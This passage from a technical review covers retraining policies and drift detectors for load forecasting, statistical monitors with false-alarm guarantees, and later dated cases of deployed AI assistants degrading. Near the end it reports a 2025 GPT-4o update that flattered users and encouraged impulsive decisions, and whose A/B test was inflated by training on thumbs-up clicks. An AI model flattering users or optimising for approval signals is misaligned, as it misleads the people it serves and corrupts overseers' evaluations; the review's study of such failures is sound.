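The comparison mixes two choices that *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) treats separately, when to retrain and which data to use. Daily retraining used the latest 56 days at the daycare center and 28 days on the heating network, while retraining after an alarm used only seven to ten days on average. Derzsi and colleagues also chose the window lengths and ADWIN's sensitivity by trying several values on the test year, which is impossible when forecasting live. Their broader finding, that every schedule they tried,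 from daily to every 28 days, beat the frozen model on average at both sites, is more reliable.

Retraining a model on a short window of data can also lead to another alarm. In late 2021, ADWIN raised an alarm on the heating network and the model was retrained. The new model's early errors probably caused the second alarm a week later.

### Small differences and harmful retraining

Earlier studies of buildings, which Derzsi and colleagues review, found smaller differences between policies. In 2020 Toquica and colleagues forecast solar output, electricity demand and indoor temperature for one building. Retraining on ADWIN's alarms did best, but the retraining strategies differed by only 2 to 5%. In 2021 Ji and colleagues found that ADWIN was about as accurate as daily retraining on an industrial park in Shanghai and needed less computing time and memory. Both studies started from a model trained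 on a single month. Derzsi and colleagues suspect that some of the gains came simply from adding more data, since a model trained only on June will improve when October data are added, even if habits haven't changed.

Mariano-Hernández, Hernández-Callejo and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Integration of Drift Detection Methods in Learning Algorithms*, trained models on three years of data from two university buildings in Spain and tested them on a fourth year. Daily retraining was the most accurate. Retraining when KSWIN detected drift, which it does by comparing two distributions, was nearly as accurate with fewer than half as many retrainings. Frequent retraining on small amounts of data helped decision trees but made deep-learning models worse.

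Retraining when a detector raises an alarm can also replace a good model with a worse one. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, forecast temperatures and valve positions 24 hours ahead for 35 heating and ventilation devices in Aachen. They combined four detectors with three types of model and compared each combination with a model that was never retrained. For heat exchangers, every combination reduced the error, by 9 to 36%. For boilers, ten of the twelve increased it. The first boiler models were already accurate, and retraining after an alarm could replace a model trained on a full year of data with one trained on as little as 28 days.

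On some device types, KSWIN always led to 14 models in the year, the same number as retraining every 28 days. The detector may therefore have been raising alarms about as often as the rules allowed. The study did not test a fixed schedule, so its results do not show whether retraining on alarms worked better than retraining at regular intervals.

### Models that already adapt

Detectors help less when part of the model updates itself. In *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) forecast three loads from a university campus. They split each forecast into a typical daily profile and a linear regression for what the profile misses. In the version that adapts fastest, the profile moves 30% of the way toward the latest reading for the same hour on the same type of day. After a lasting change, it covers 83%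 of the distance to the new level in five working days.

They inserted artificial changes into the campus data, adding 2 or 4 kW at once or gradually over about six weeks. Some of the changes later reversed. They then compared no retraining, retraining every 30 days and retraining on ADWIN's alarms. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for one campus load, averaged over six inserted changes. A MASE of 1 means the forecast was as accurate as repeating the load from a week earlier.

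| Profile | No retraining | Every 30 days | On ADWIN's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.43 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Updated with each reading | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With a fixed profile, retraining when ADWIN detected drift recovered most of the lost accuracy, but did slightly worse than retraining on a fixed schedule. With the self-updating profile, neither kind of retraining made any real difference. The inserted changes suit the self-updating profile because they shift every hour's load by the same amount and don't alter its response to weather. But the self-updating profiles also needed no retraining for three Portuguese customers whose load really had changed.

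Saving computing time was a weak reason to use the detector in this comparison. The slowest neural network took 517 seconds to train on a desktop computer. A year of monthly retraining raised the total to about 541 seconds, and a year of retraining only after ADWIN's alarms raised it to about 529, some 12 seconds less.

Jagait, Fekri and colleagues (2021), in *Load Forecasting Under Concept Drift*, also relied on continuous updating. They forecast the load of four homes in Ontario from three years of hourly readings. They used a neural network that learns from each new batch of data and a rolling ARIMA, a statistical model that forecasts from recent values and errors and follows changes more quickly. They used drift detectors only to describe the homes, so they did not test whether an alarm improves a forecast.

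It does include a simpler reaction. In one version, the system switched to whichever model had done better on the last batch, provided the gap was large enough. Averaging the two models gave a lower mean squared error than switching. Raising the threshold, so that the system switched less often, also reduced the error. With data this noisy, a model's better result on one batch is weak evidence that it will do better on the next.

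### Alarms against a monthly schedule

Daily retraining is hard for a detector to beat, but many organizations retrain monthly, as Hertel and colleagues did in their load benchmark. The best test of alarms against a monthly schedule is *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch bank ING. It forecast how much processor capacity and memory eight machines would need over the next two weeks, using 16 series that covered about nine months.

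The FEDD detector summarizes the latest two weeks of a series with features such as its variance and the correlation between successive readings. It raises an alarm when these features move away from those of an eight-week reference period. At the end of each week, the system retrains if there was an alarm. This required 50 to 67% fewer retrainings than the monthly schedule. Forecasts were better for seven series, unchanged for one and worse for eight, and most of the differences were below 6%. On average, retraining on alarms made the error 0.8% larger.

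The exception was the memory use of Machine 3, where the error was 19.2% larger. This machine's load changed often, suddenly and briefly. FEDD stops monitoring after each alarm until it has collected data for a new reference period, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues think it missed changes during these pauses. The first retraining also came too early to include much of the new pattern. They suggest retraining on a schedule for volatile series like this one and in response to alarms for the rest.

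Alarms can do worse than a schedule for reasons other than triggering fewer retrainings. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared the two on artificial data with a budget of five retrainings. The schedule did better after abrupt changes, with 70.3% accuracy against 61.4% for ADWIN, and under gradual change, with 71.2% against 55.2%. When old patterns kept coming back, ADWIN was slightly ahead, at 57.8% against 56.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A detector has to wait until enough errors have accumulated, and under a budget it can waste retrainings on false alarms.

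The best retraining interval depends on the data. For models trained on many products at once, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval was three to four weeks for M5, a set of daily sales from Walmart stores, and eight to ten weeks for a second dataset. Forecasts of the full range of possible sales needed retraining about twice as often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also concluded that such models do not need continuous retraining to be accurate. They learn from so many series that a few more weeks of data add little. A grid operator has far fewer series, so Hertel and colleagues' comparison of monthly and yearly retraining is better evidence for load.

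### The four policies side by side

The first four columns of figures in the table give the error as a percentage of the error without updates. They come from Bayram and colleagues (at the 15% setting), Derzsi and colleagues' two sites (with ADWIN), and Heidrich and colleagues' campus load. A dash means the study did not test the policy.

| Policy | Nine homes | Daycare center | Heating network | Campus load | Cost | False alarms |
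|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Nothing after the first training | None |
| Retrain on a schedule | – | 74 | 58 | 47 | 365 new models a year if daily, 12 if monthly | None |
| Retrain on an alarm | 76 | 91 | 73 | 51 | €76 for the nine homes; 27 to 34 models a year at Derzsi and colleagues' sites | Each causes a needless retraining, often on little data |
| Update continuously | 55 | – | – | 43 | €212 for the nine homes; under a second in all for the campus load | None, but every unusual day moves the forecast |

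Retraining on an alarm was better than never updating in all four columns, but worse than scheduled retraining or continuous updating wherever a study included them. The difference was small for the campus load, where the schedule was monthly, and large where the alternative was daily. A grid operator can retrain a few dozen models every night, so these results give it little reason to wait for an alarm.

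The forecasts for the homes, the daycare center and the heating network were only one hour ahead, so the models could use very recent readings. Derzsi and colleagues think this is partly why their frozen daycare model performed as well as it did. In day-ahead forecasting, an outdated model may lose more accuracy, and updating it may help more.

### Changes without a date

The false alarm column has no rates because, for most of these data, nobody can tell which alarms were false. The house with 20 alarms in two months may have had several real changes or none. Bayram and colleagues define detection delay but note that the true date of a change in real data is usually uncertain, so researchers judge detectors by forecast accuracy instead. Žliobaitė and Bifet had already criticized this practice in work on the Australian price data.

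Detectors give different results even on the same load data. Jagait and colleagues ran DDM, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test on their four homes. DDM found no drifts in the first home and five in the second, while ADWIN found more in the first than in the second. Without a record of what the residents did, neither detector can be shown to be wrong. The number of alarms was also a poor guide to how hard a home was to forecast. The first home had the largest errors of the four but few alarms by most methods.

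Seven of the studies in this section that used data from homes, buildings, ING and retail supply chains ran a detector and described its results in detail. Only two of the seven report a detection delay. Heidrich and colleagues could have measured the delay, since they chose the dates of the changes they inserted, but they reported only accuracy and computing time.

One of the two delays is for a real event, the closure of a daycare center on Monday, March 16, 2020. DDM raised its alarm on Thursday, March 19, about as fast as a CUSUM would have on the French or PJM errors of the same month. DDM raised about nine alarms that year. If they had fallen at random, the chance of one landing in the first four days of the closure would have been roughly one in ten, so the timing is good evidence, though not proof, that the detector caught the closure. DDM's earlier warning came in the week before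 the closure, so the new model trained partly on days when the center was still open.

A government order gave that change an unusually clear date. The heating network has no such date because it grew one building at a time. Even a sudden event can have several defensible dates, as the 2020 drop in PJM's load did.

Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the changes themselves. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) did this for supply chains, explaining that real drift comes without labels or timing. It altered the M5 sales data for a random 20% of products from day 1,800 onward. Demand fell by a fifth at once in one scenario, declined gradually in another, and became three times as variable in a third. The system raised an alarm when at least three of its four detectors signalled drift. One detector monitored forecast errors, one the inputs, and one the patterns in the errors,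 and the fourth was a CUSUM.

The system detected 98% of the simulated drifts, with a false alarm rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. The detector that watched forecast errors caught 92% by itself but took 12 days. Few forecasting studies report such figures. The short delay is better evidence that the system works than the 98% detection rate. The altered data continued for 113 days, and Alam and colleagues say that their false alarm rate means about one needless retraining a month. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would have about a 97% chance of raising at least one in 113 days, so it would score almost as well if any alarm in that period counts as a detection. Its median delay, however, would be about three weeks.

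The system's fast detection comes with far more false alarms than a CUSUM with the usual settings would give on independent daily readings. Its detection delay also depends on the changes that Alam and colleagues simulated, and a sudden 20% drop is easier to detect than most slow changes in electricity demand. Their estimated savings, up to 417 times the cost, are relative to leaving the drift uncorrected, not to retraining every month.

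### What an alarm is worth

The case for detectors is strongest where each retraining needs people as well as computers. At ING, a data scientist has to check each new model before it goes into use, and the bank expects to forecast far more than 16 series. Halving the number of retrainings halves the checking. It also frees computing time to try more settings for each model, which could improve the remaining retrainings, although Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did not test this.

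Bayram and colleagues argue that the dates of alarms can also help a utility understand when and why its customers' habits shifted, whereas daily updating corrects the forecast without leaving such a record. A utility can have both if it updates its forecasting model daily and runs the detector on a frozen copy, like those used for the backcasts of 2020. A false alarm then wastes only the time someone spends investigating it.

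That time limits how sensitive the detector can be. Bayram and colleagues mention a typical low-voltage power line serving about 70 homes. If every home had a detector at the 7% setting and nobody's habits changed, the utility should expect about five alarms a day from that line.

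## Monitors with proven error rates, and what they cannot see, 2021 to 2026

Few of the detectors in those tests come with a limit on false alarms over their whole working life. ADWIN's guarantee, for example, applies to each check separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows the longer it runs. Since 2021 statisticians have developed monitors that a forecaster can check after every reading, for years, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The proofs need few assumptions, but load errors violate some of those assumptions.

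### A bet against the forecast

A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the forecaster runs it once. If the forecaster reruns it as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten checks and approaches 100% as the checks continue. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrated this problem in simulations and found that the usual correction, dividing the 5% among all the checks, makes the test much less able to detect real changes.

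The newer monitors track the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that a model's forecasts will miss too often. Suppose the model gives a 90% prediction interval with each forecast, a range that should contain the actual load nine times out of ten. A miss is a load outside that range. The gambler starts with $1. Each miss multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each hit multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The denominators are the stated rates of misses and hits, and the numerators are the rates the bet is designed for. If the stated rates are correct, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair.

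The alarm goes off at $20. If more than 5% of fair games reached $20, a gambler who started with $1 and always stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. This result, known as Ville's inequality, dates from 1939.

If half the outcomes fall outside the interval, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.5 × ln 3 + 0.5 × ln 0.78 = 0.42 per observation, so it takes about 7 observations to reach the alarm threshold of ln 20 = 3.0. If only 15% fall outside, the same bet loses about 5% per observation and will probably never raise an alarm, because it makes money only when the miss rate is above about 19%. The fixed bet that grows fastest at a 15% miss rate multiplies the money by 1.5 after a miss and 0.94 after a hit. It needs about 245 observations,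 or eight months of daily readings, to raise an alarm.

A forecaster who doesn't know the size of the change can put 50 cents on each bet. One bet then has to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20, so the delays rise to about 9 and 301 observations.

### Betting on ranks

Conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past errors, can provide the 90% guarantee. It sorts the last 99 errors by size, from smallest to largest, and uses the 90th as the margin. If the 90th is 1,800 MW, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 1,800 MW. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it falls within the interval 90% of the time. Unlike the CUSUM tables, this method doesn't require a normal distribution or a known σ.

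*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the rank of each error, not only whether it was a miss. It calculates p, the share of errors so far that are smaller than the latest one, with ties broken at random. If the errors are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bet multiplies its money by p + 0.5, so it gains 40% when p is 0.9 and loses 40% when p is 0.1. A second bets the opposite way, and a third keeps its money. A little money moves among the three at each step. Their total is called a conformal test martingale, where a martingale is the record of a fair game.

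In one experiment, models trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines were switched to red wines. The monitor raised an alarm when its bets had multiplied its starting money by 100, a threshold that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The median delay was between 55 and 156 red wines, depending on the model. When the monitor ranked the errors by size and ignored their sign, the delay was between 88 and 720. The sign of the errors also matters in load forecasting.

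### The cost of a quiet year

Money staked on fair bets keeps its value on average, but only because a few very lucky runs make up for the losses in most others. In the interval example, the money typically shrinks by 11% per ordinary day, so when a change comes, the monitor has to win back those losses before it can raise an alarm.

Vovk and colleagues borrowed the solution from Page's CUSUM and measured how much the money has grown since its lowest point. This gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the average time to a false alarm is at least as long as the threshold. With daily readings, a threshold of 365 gives an average of at least a year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, kept the limit by starting a new bet with every reading, with stakes that shrink over time and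 add up to at most $1. The table shows the approximate delays, in days, for both methods in the interval example when half the outcomes start to fall outside the interval.

| Ordinary days before the change | One continuing bet, 5% limit | A new bet every day, 5% limit | Growth since lowest point, threshold 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| 30 | 15 | 22 | 14 |
| 365 | 107 | 28 | 14 |

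Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that the detection delay of older conformal monitors can grow in proportion to the quiet period before a change, while the delay of their own method grows only with the logarithm of that period. For late changes, no detector with the same guarantee can do better. In a simulated shift of 1.2 standard deviations, their method's delay was up to about 350 times shorter.

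A change that comes early causes a different problem, because each rank compares the latest error with all errors so far, and eventually most of those errors follow the change. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their bets stop growing for this reason. Something similar happens with the Page-Hinkley test.

### Alarms only for harm

A rank-based monitor raises an alarm for any change in the errors, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted alarms only when a model gets substantially worse. Their method uses labeled data from before deployment to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the model's normal error rate. After deployment, it calculates a lower estimate of the average error so far, which stays valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the user sets. In one test, they set the tolerance at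 5 percentage points and added three levels of fog to photographs. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm.

The error rate may drift in any way, as long as the data points are independent and the error has a maximum. But the average since deployment responds slowly after a long good period. If 10% of outcomes fall outside an interval for a year and then 50% do, the average takes about 52 more days to pass 15%, and any allowance for uncertainty lengthens the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at each reading, which guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms but does not limit the chance of ever having one.

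### Seasons and correlated errors

Load errors are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. The betting proof requires the chance of a miss to be at most 10% at every step, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose that 10% of hourly loads fall outside the interval over the year, but that after one miss the chance of another is 60%. Three misses in a row, enough to turn $1 into $27, then happen about every 70 hours, compared with about every 46 days if misses were independent.

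Seasonal changes in the miss rate cause slower false alarms. If an interval misses 5% of the time in summer and 20% in winter, a betting-based monitor tuned to a 20% miss rate will typically raise an alarm after about 67 days of an ordinary winter.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with the second problem by weighting past errors. If very cold days are three times as common now as in the record, each past cold day counts three times, so the monitor compares winter errors mainly with other winter errors. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from old ones. When Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift in the inputs of medical spending data that did not make the predictions worse, the standard conformal monitor raised an alarm and the weighted one did not.

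WATCH also runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If both monitors raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, it is probably concept drift. A lockdown that began in a record cold spell would set off both, and the diagnosis would miss the concept drift.

Weighting does not solve the problem of correlation. The proof for WATCH assumes that a new reading can depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition by mistake. Hourly load errors break it, so a load forecaster who wants the guarantee still has to remove the correlation first.

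Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly the methods detected concept drift on three datasets. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was capped at 1%, conformal monitors took 115 to 192 readings on average, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 475 to 813. Under the looser guarantee of an average of 20,000 readings between false alarms, conformal monitors took 102 to 157 and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 111 to 193, with the two tied on bike rentals. Much of the conformal monitors' advantage therefore depends on which guarantee the user wants.

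### Intervals that correct themselves

Another response to shifting data is to adjust the interval after every outcome and do without an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a running setting, α(t), for the share of outcomes that the interval should miss:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

Here α is the target share of misses, say 0.1, and miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With their step size, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any data, including correlated and seasonal data.

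The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over the whole stream. After T readings, the share of misses is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the target, where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, that is about 50 percentage points for a year of daily forecasts, which is too loose to be useful, and 1.8 points for 10,000 hourly readings. A larger step tightens the bound sooner but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the miss-rate setting from 0.1 to below zero, and the next interval is infinitely wide.

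*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) avoids this by adjusting the width directly. Like the PID controllers common in engineering, the method combines responses to the current error, the accumulated error and the expected change. In the first part, a miss might widen the interval by 450 MW and a hit narrow it by 50 MW. The second part responds more strongly when too many misses have accumulated. The third is a small forecasting model, the "scorecaster", which predicts the next errors from patterns such as the time of day.

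The test used the first 2,000 half-hourly readings of demand in the New South Wales record, or about six weeks. The table gives results for a simple regression on the last three readings and for a Transformer, a type of neural network. Widths are fractions of the range of demand.

| | Regression, Gibbs and Candès | Regression, PID | Transformer, Gibbs and Candès | Transformer, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
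| Outcomes inside the interval | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Median width | 0.406 | 0.178 | 0.426 | 0.175 |
| Width exceeded 10% of the time | 0.672 | 0.236 | infinite | 0.233 |

All four come within a tenth of a point of the target, but some of the intervals are useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the scorecaster capturing the daily cycle, and they expect gains this large only when the underlying forecaster is poor. A good load model already includes the time of day. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) extends the approach by combining PID control with expert aggregation.

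Intervals like these are designed to keep the share of misses near 10%, so a monitor that counts misses won't detect a change. Interval width is a better signal, because a doubling since last month indicates a problem even if the share of misses is exactly on target.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

The methods described so far all need the actual outcomes. A monitor that receives only a model's inputs cannot detect a change in load that leaves those inputs the same. Suppose a model forecasts load from temperature and the calendar, and load is 10% lower one spring because offices are empty. The weather and dates are the same as they would be with the offices open, so the monitor receives the same data either way. If it raises an alarm when the offices are empty, it would also raise one when they are open.

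The general form compares the probability of an alarm in the two worlds. For any rule based on n inputs,

|P₁(alarm) − P₂(alarm)| ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of those n inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In pure concept drift the inputs have the same distribution, so TV is zero, and a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 5% chance of detecting the change. More inputs or a better detector wouldn't help, and neither would the model's confidence, because the model calculates it from the inputs.

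*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this result and tests it on images. A second model predicted how likely the classifier was to be wrong on each image, and Sanderink averaged those predictions over 10,000 images. The averages separated corrupted batches from clean ones with a score of 0.955, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, the score was exactly 0.500. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also found that none of its indicators moved under pure concept drift.

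Even with outcomes available, a monitor can miss some changes, but some of these are harmless. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes in which inputs and outcomes move together along the line the model has already learned, so the distribution of errors stays the same. For example, if a warm spell raises load by exactly the amount the model expects, the model needs no repair.

Load forecasters rarely face the worst case, missing outcomes, for long. Their models usually take the previous day's load as an input, so Tuesday's load is available by Wednesday. For a model that approves loans or screens patients, outcomes may not be available for months.

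### What monitors without outcomes assume

A monitor can work without outcomes if some assumption links them to the inputs. The simplest is covariate shift, where the model's error rate for each kind of input stays the same, so a forecaster can work out the new overall rate from the new mix of inputs. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes instead that the mix of inputs for each outcome stays the same while the outcomes become more or less common. If flu spreads but its symptoms don't change, for instance, a forecaster can work out the number of cases from the mix of symptoms.

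Some gradual concept drift can also be detected if there is data from the period when the change happens. Suppose two groups of customers slowly trade places in the data. The first and last months look identical, but someone who follows the groups from month to month can see them move. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes this exception.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error from the inputs, and use labeled data to choose a cut-off above which the true error is usually large. After deployment, the monitor flags and counts the cases above the cut-off. The limit on false alarms holds if flagged cases with small true errors become no more common, on average, than in the labeled data.

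That assumption can fail in load forecasting. Suppose a model has always forecast load poorly on hot days, and then efficient air conditioners make those days easier to forecast. A heatwave will now produce many flagged days with small errors, and possibly a false alarm. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss changes. If offices empty but the inputs stay the same, the number of flagged cases doesn't change.

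Amoukou and colleagues' first large test left certain groups out of the training data and brought them back later. This mostly changes the inputs, which suits the method. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The second test trained models on 2014 US census data from one state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the shifts the monitor missed were probably small.

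### Late and sampled outcomes

Checking a random sample of outcomes restores the ability to detect concept drift. In the betting example, the monitor doesn't bet on unchecked cases, so the 5% limit still holds. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions a day and someone checks five at random. The alarm sounds on the second day if half the outcomes fall outside the promised range, but takes 245 checks, or 49 days, if 15% do.

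Late outcomes add their own waiting time to the delay. If each outcome arrives 30 days after the decision, the two alarms come on about day 32 and day 79. The delay is harder to calculate when some outcomes take longer to arrive than others. A borrower can default in the second month but can't finish repaying a five-year loan until the fifth year, so the first outcomes to arrive make the model look worse than it is. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a shift in the inputs as an early warning during the wait. Such a warning could also be a reason to check more cases.

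*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gets a more precise estimate from a small sample by adding labels from a second model. Suppose that model judges 950 unchecked decisions and finds 12% of them wrong. On 50 decisions that people have also checked, it finds 5 wrong, and the people find those 5 and 4 others. The model missed errors in 4 of the 50 decisions, or 8%, so the estimate becomes 12% + 8% = 20%. The standard error is about 4.0 percentage points, against 5.4 for the 50 checked decisions alone, so the second model's labels add as much precision as about 43 extra checks.

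The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is bad, because the checked cases correct its bias. Methods that use no outcomes, by contrast, rely on assumptions that Zhang and colleagues describe as difficult to verify. Their own method still needs the checked cases to be a random sample. If people check only the decisions that customers complain about, the correction will be wrong by an unknown amount.

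Forecasts over several weeks can also be checked early, because part of the outcome is known before the period ends. Sanderink's model ranked stocks by their expected return over 20 trading days. A monitor that compared the ranking with returns partway through that period raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than one using a smoothed average of full results. The test was a simulation on past data for at most 100 companies linked to AI, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

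## Monitoring deployed AI systems, 2023 to 2026

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can also get worse after release. Both companies have published dated accounts of how this happened, so readers can trace each failure from start to repair, as they can for the grid operators in 2020.

The causes are mostly different. In 2020, conditions changed while the load models stayed the same. In most of the AI cases, users kept making much the same requests, but the company changed the model or the software around it.

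### The same questions, three months apart

Early evidence came from researchers outside OpenAI. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give if the two kinds were equally common. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

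Part of the drop came from GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow prompts that asked it to reason step by step. The test therefore showed a change in how the model responded to one style of prompt, which is weaker evidence that it had become worse at mathematics. Software that relied on such prompts would have been affected in either case.

Comparing two versions doesn't show when the behavior changed between them, and Chen and colleagues described the timing of the updates as opaque. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT more often, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. If a change is equally likely on any day, the next check comes six or seven weeks later on average when checks are three months apart, and half a day later when they are daily. Random variation in the answers lengthens both delays.

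### Flattery that scored well

OpenAI took three days to notice the problem with its best-known bad update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, and staff watched user feedback and other signals over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints.

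Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. But its scores on standard tests looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it relied on these results over the testers' impressions when it decided to launch.

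That A/B test is particularly hard to trust because one of the things it measured was how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added those clicks to the model's training signals. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. A load forecaster would have the same problem if its forecasts could shift meter readings toward the predicted values.

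As with PJM's dispatchers, the repair came before the explanation. OpenAI gave its early assessment on May 2, several days after restoring the old version. It found that several changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check, though each had looked beneficial alone.

### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Three months later Claude's answers got worse because of faults in the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the first fault far worse, and complaints jumped. In the worst hour, on August 31, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.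 InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same figure.

The first fault ran for 24 days before complaints rose sharply. Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes and put fixes in place, and the last fixes reached all servers by September 18. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find the faults, according to its running public notice about the problem, *Model output quality* (2025).

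The misrouting was hard to detect when it affected only 0.8% of requests. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad and that half of the misrouted requests get a bad answer. The overall share of bad answers then rises from 5% to 5.36%, and someone would have to grade about 33,000 answers before the rise was three times its standard error. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the share would be 12.2%, and grading about 80 answers would be enough. If the graders had sorted the answers by server, ten from the affected group would usually have been enough even in the first week.

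Nobody sorted the complaints that way, and their pattern was confusing. The first fault sent messages to the wrong server. Once that happened to one message, its follow-ups usually went there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the program that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

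A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a rare problem with dropped words had hidden the third fault. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but a deeper error remained. PJM's bad economic forecast had once hidden a failing load model in a similar way.

Anthropic's routine tests were not sensitive enough to detect any of this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported.

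### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The next case with clear dates involves Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month and a half of complaints to three changes, none of them to the models.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits were making the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that the change would make answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. No detector could have settled this case, because Anthropic had measured the effect correctly but misjudged what its users would prefer.

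A fault in the second change was harder to find. From March 26, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments hid the fault when staff tried to reproduce it. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

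The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic released it on April 16 after several weeks of testing found no problems. The company then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the score is a pass rate near 60% and the drop is three percentage points, each version needs about 2,100 independent attempts before the gap is twice its standard error. Running both versions on identical tasks reduces that number, but a test of a few hundred tasks would still often miss it. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. The three changes also reached different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like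 a vague, general decline.

### Models that misjudged where they were

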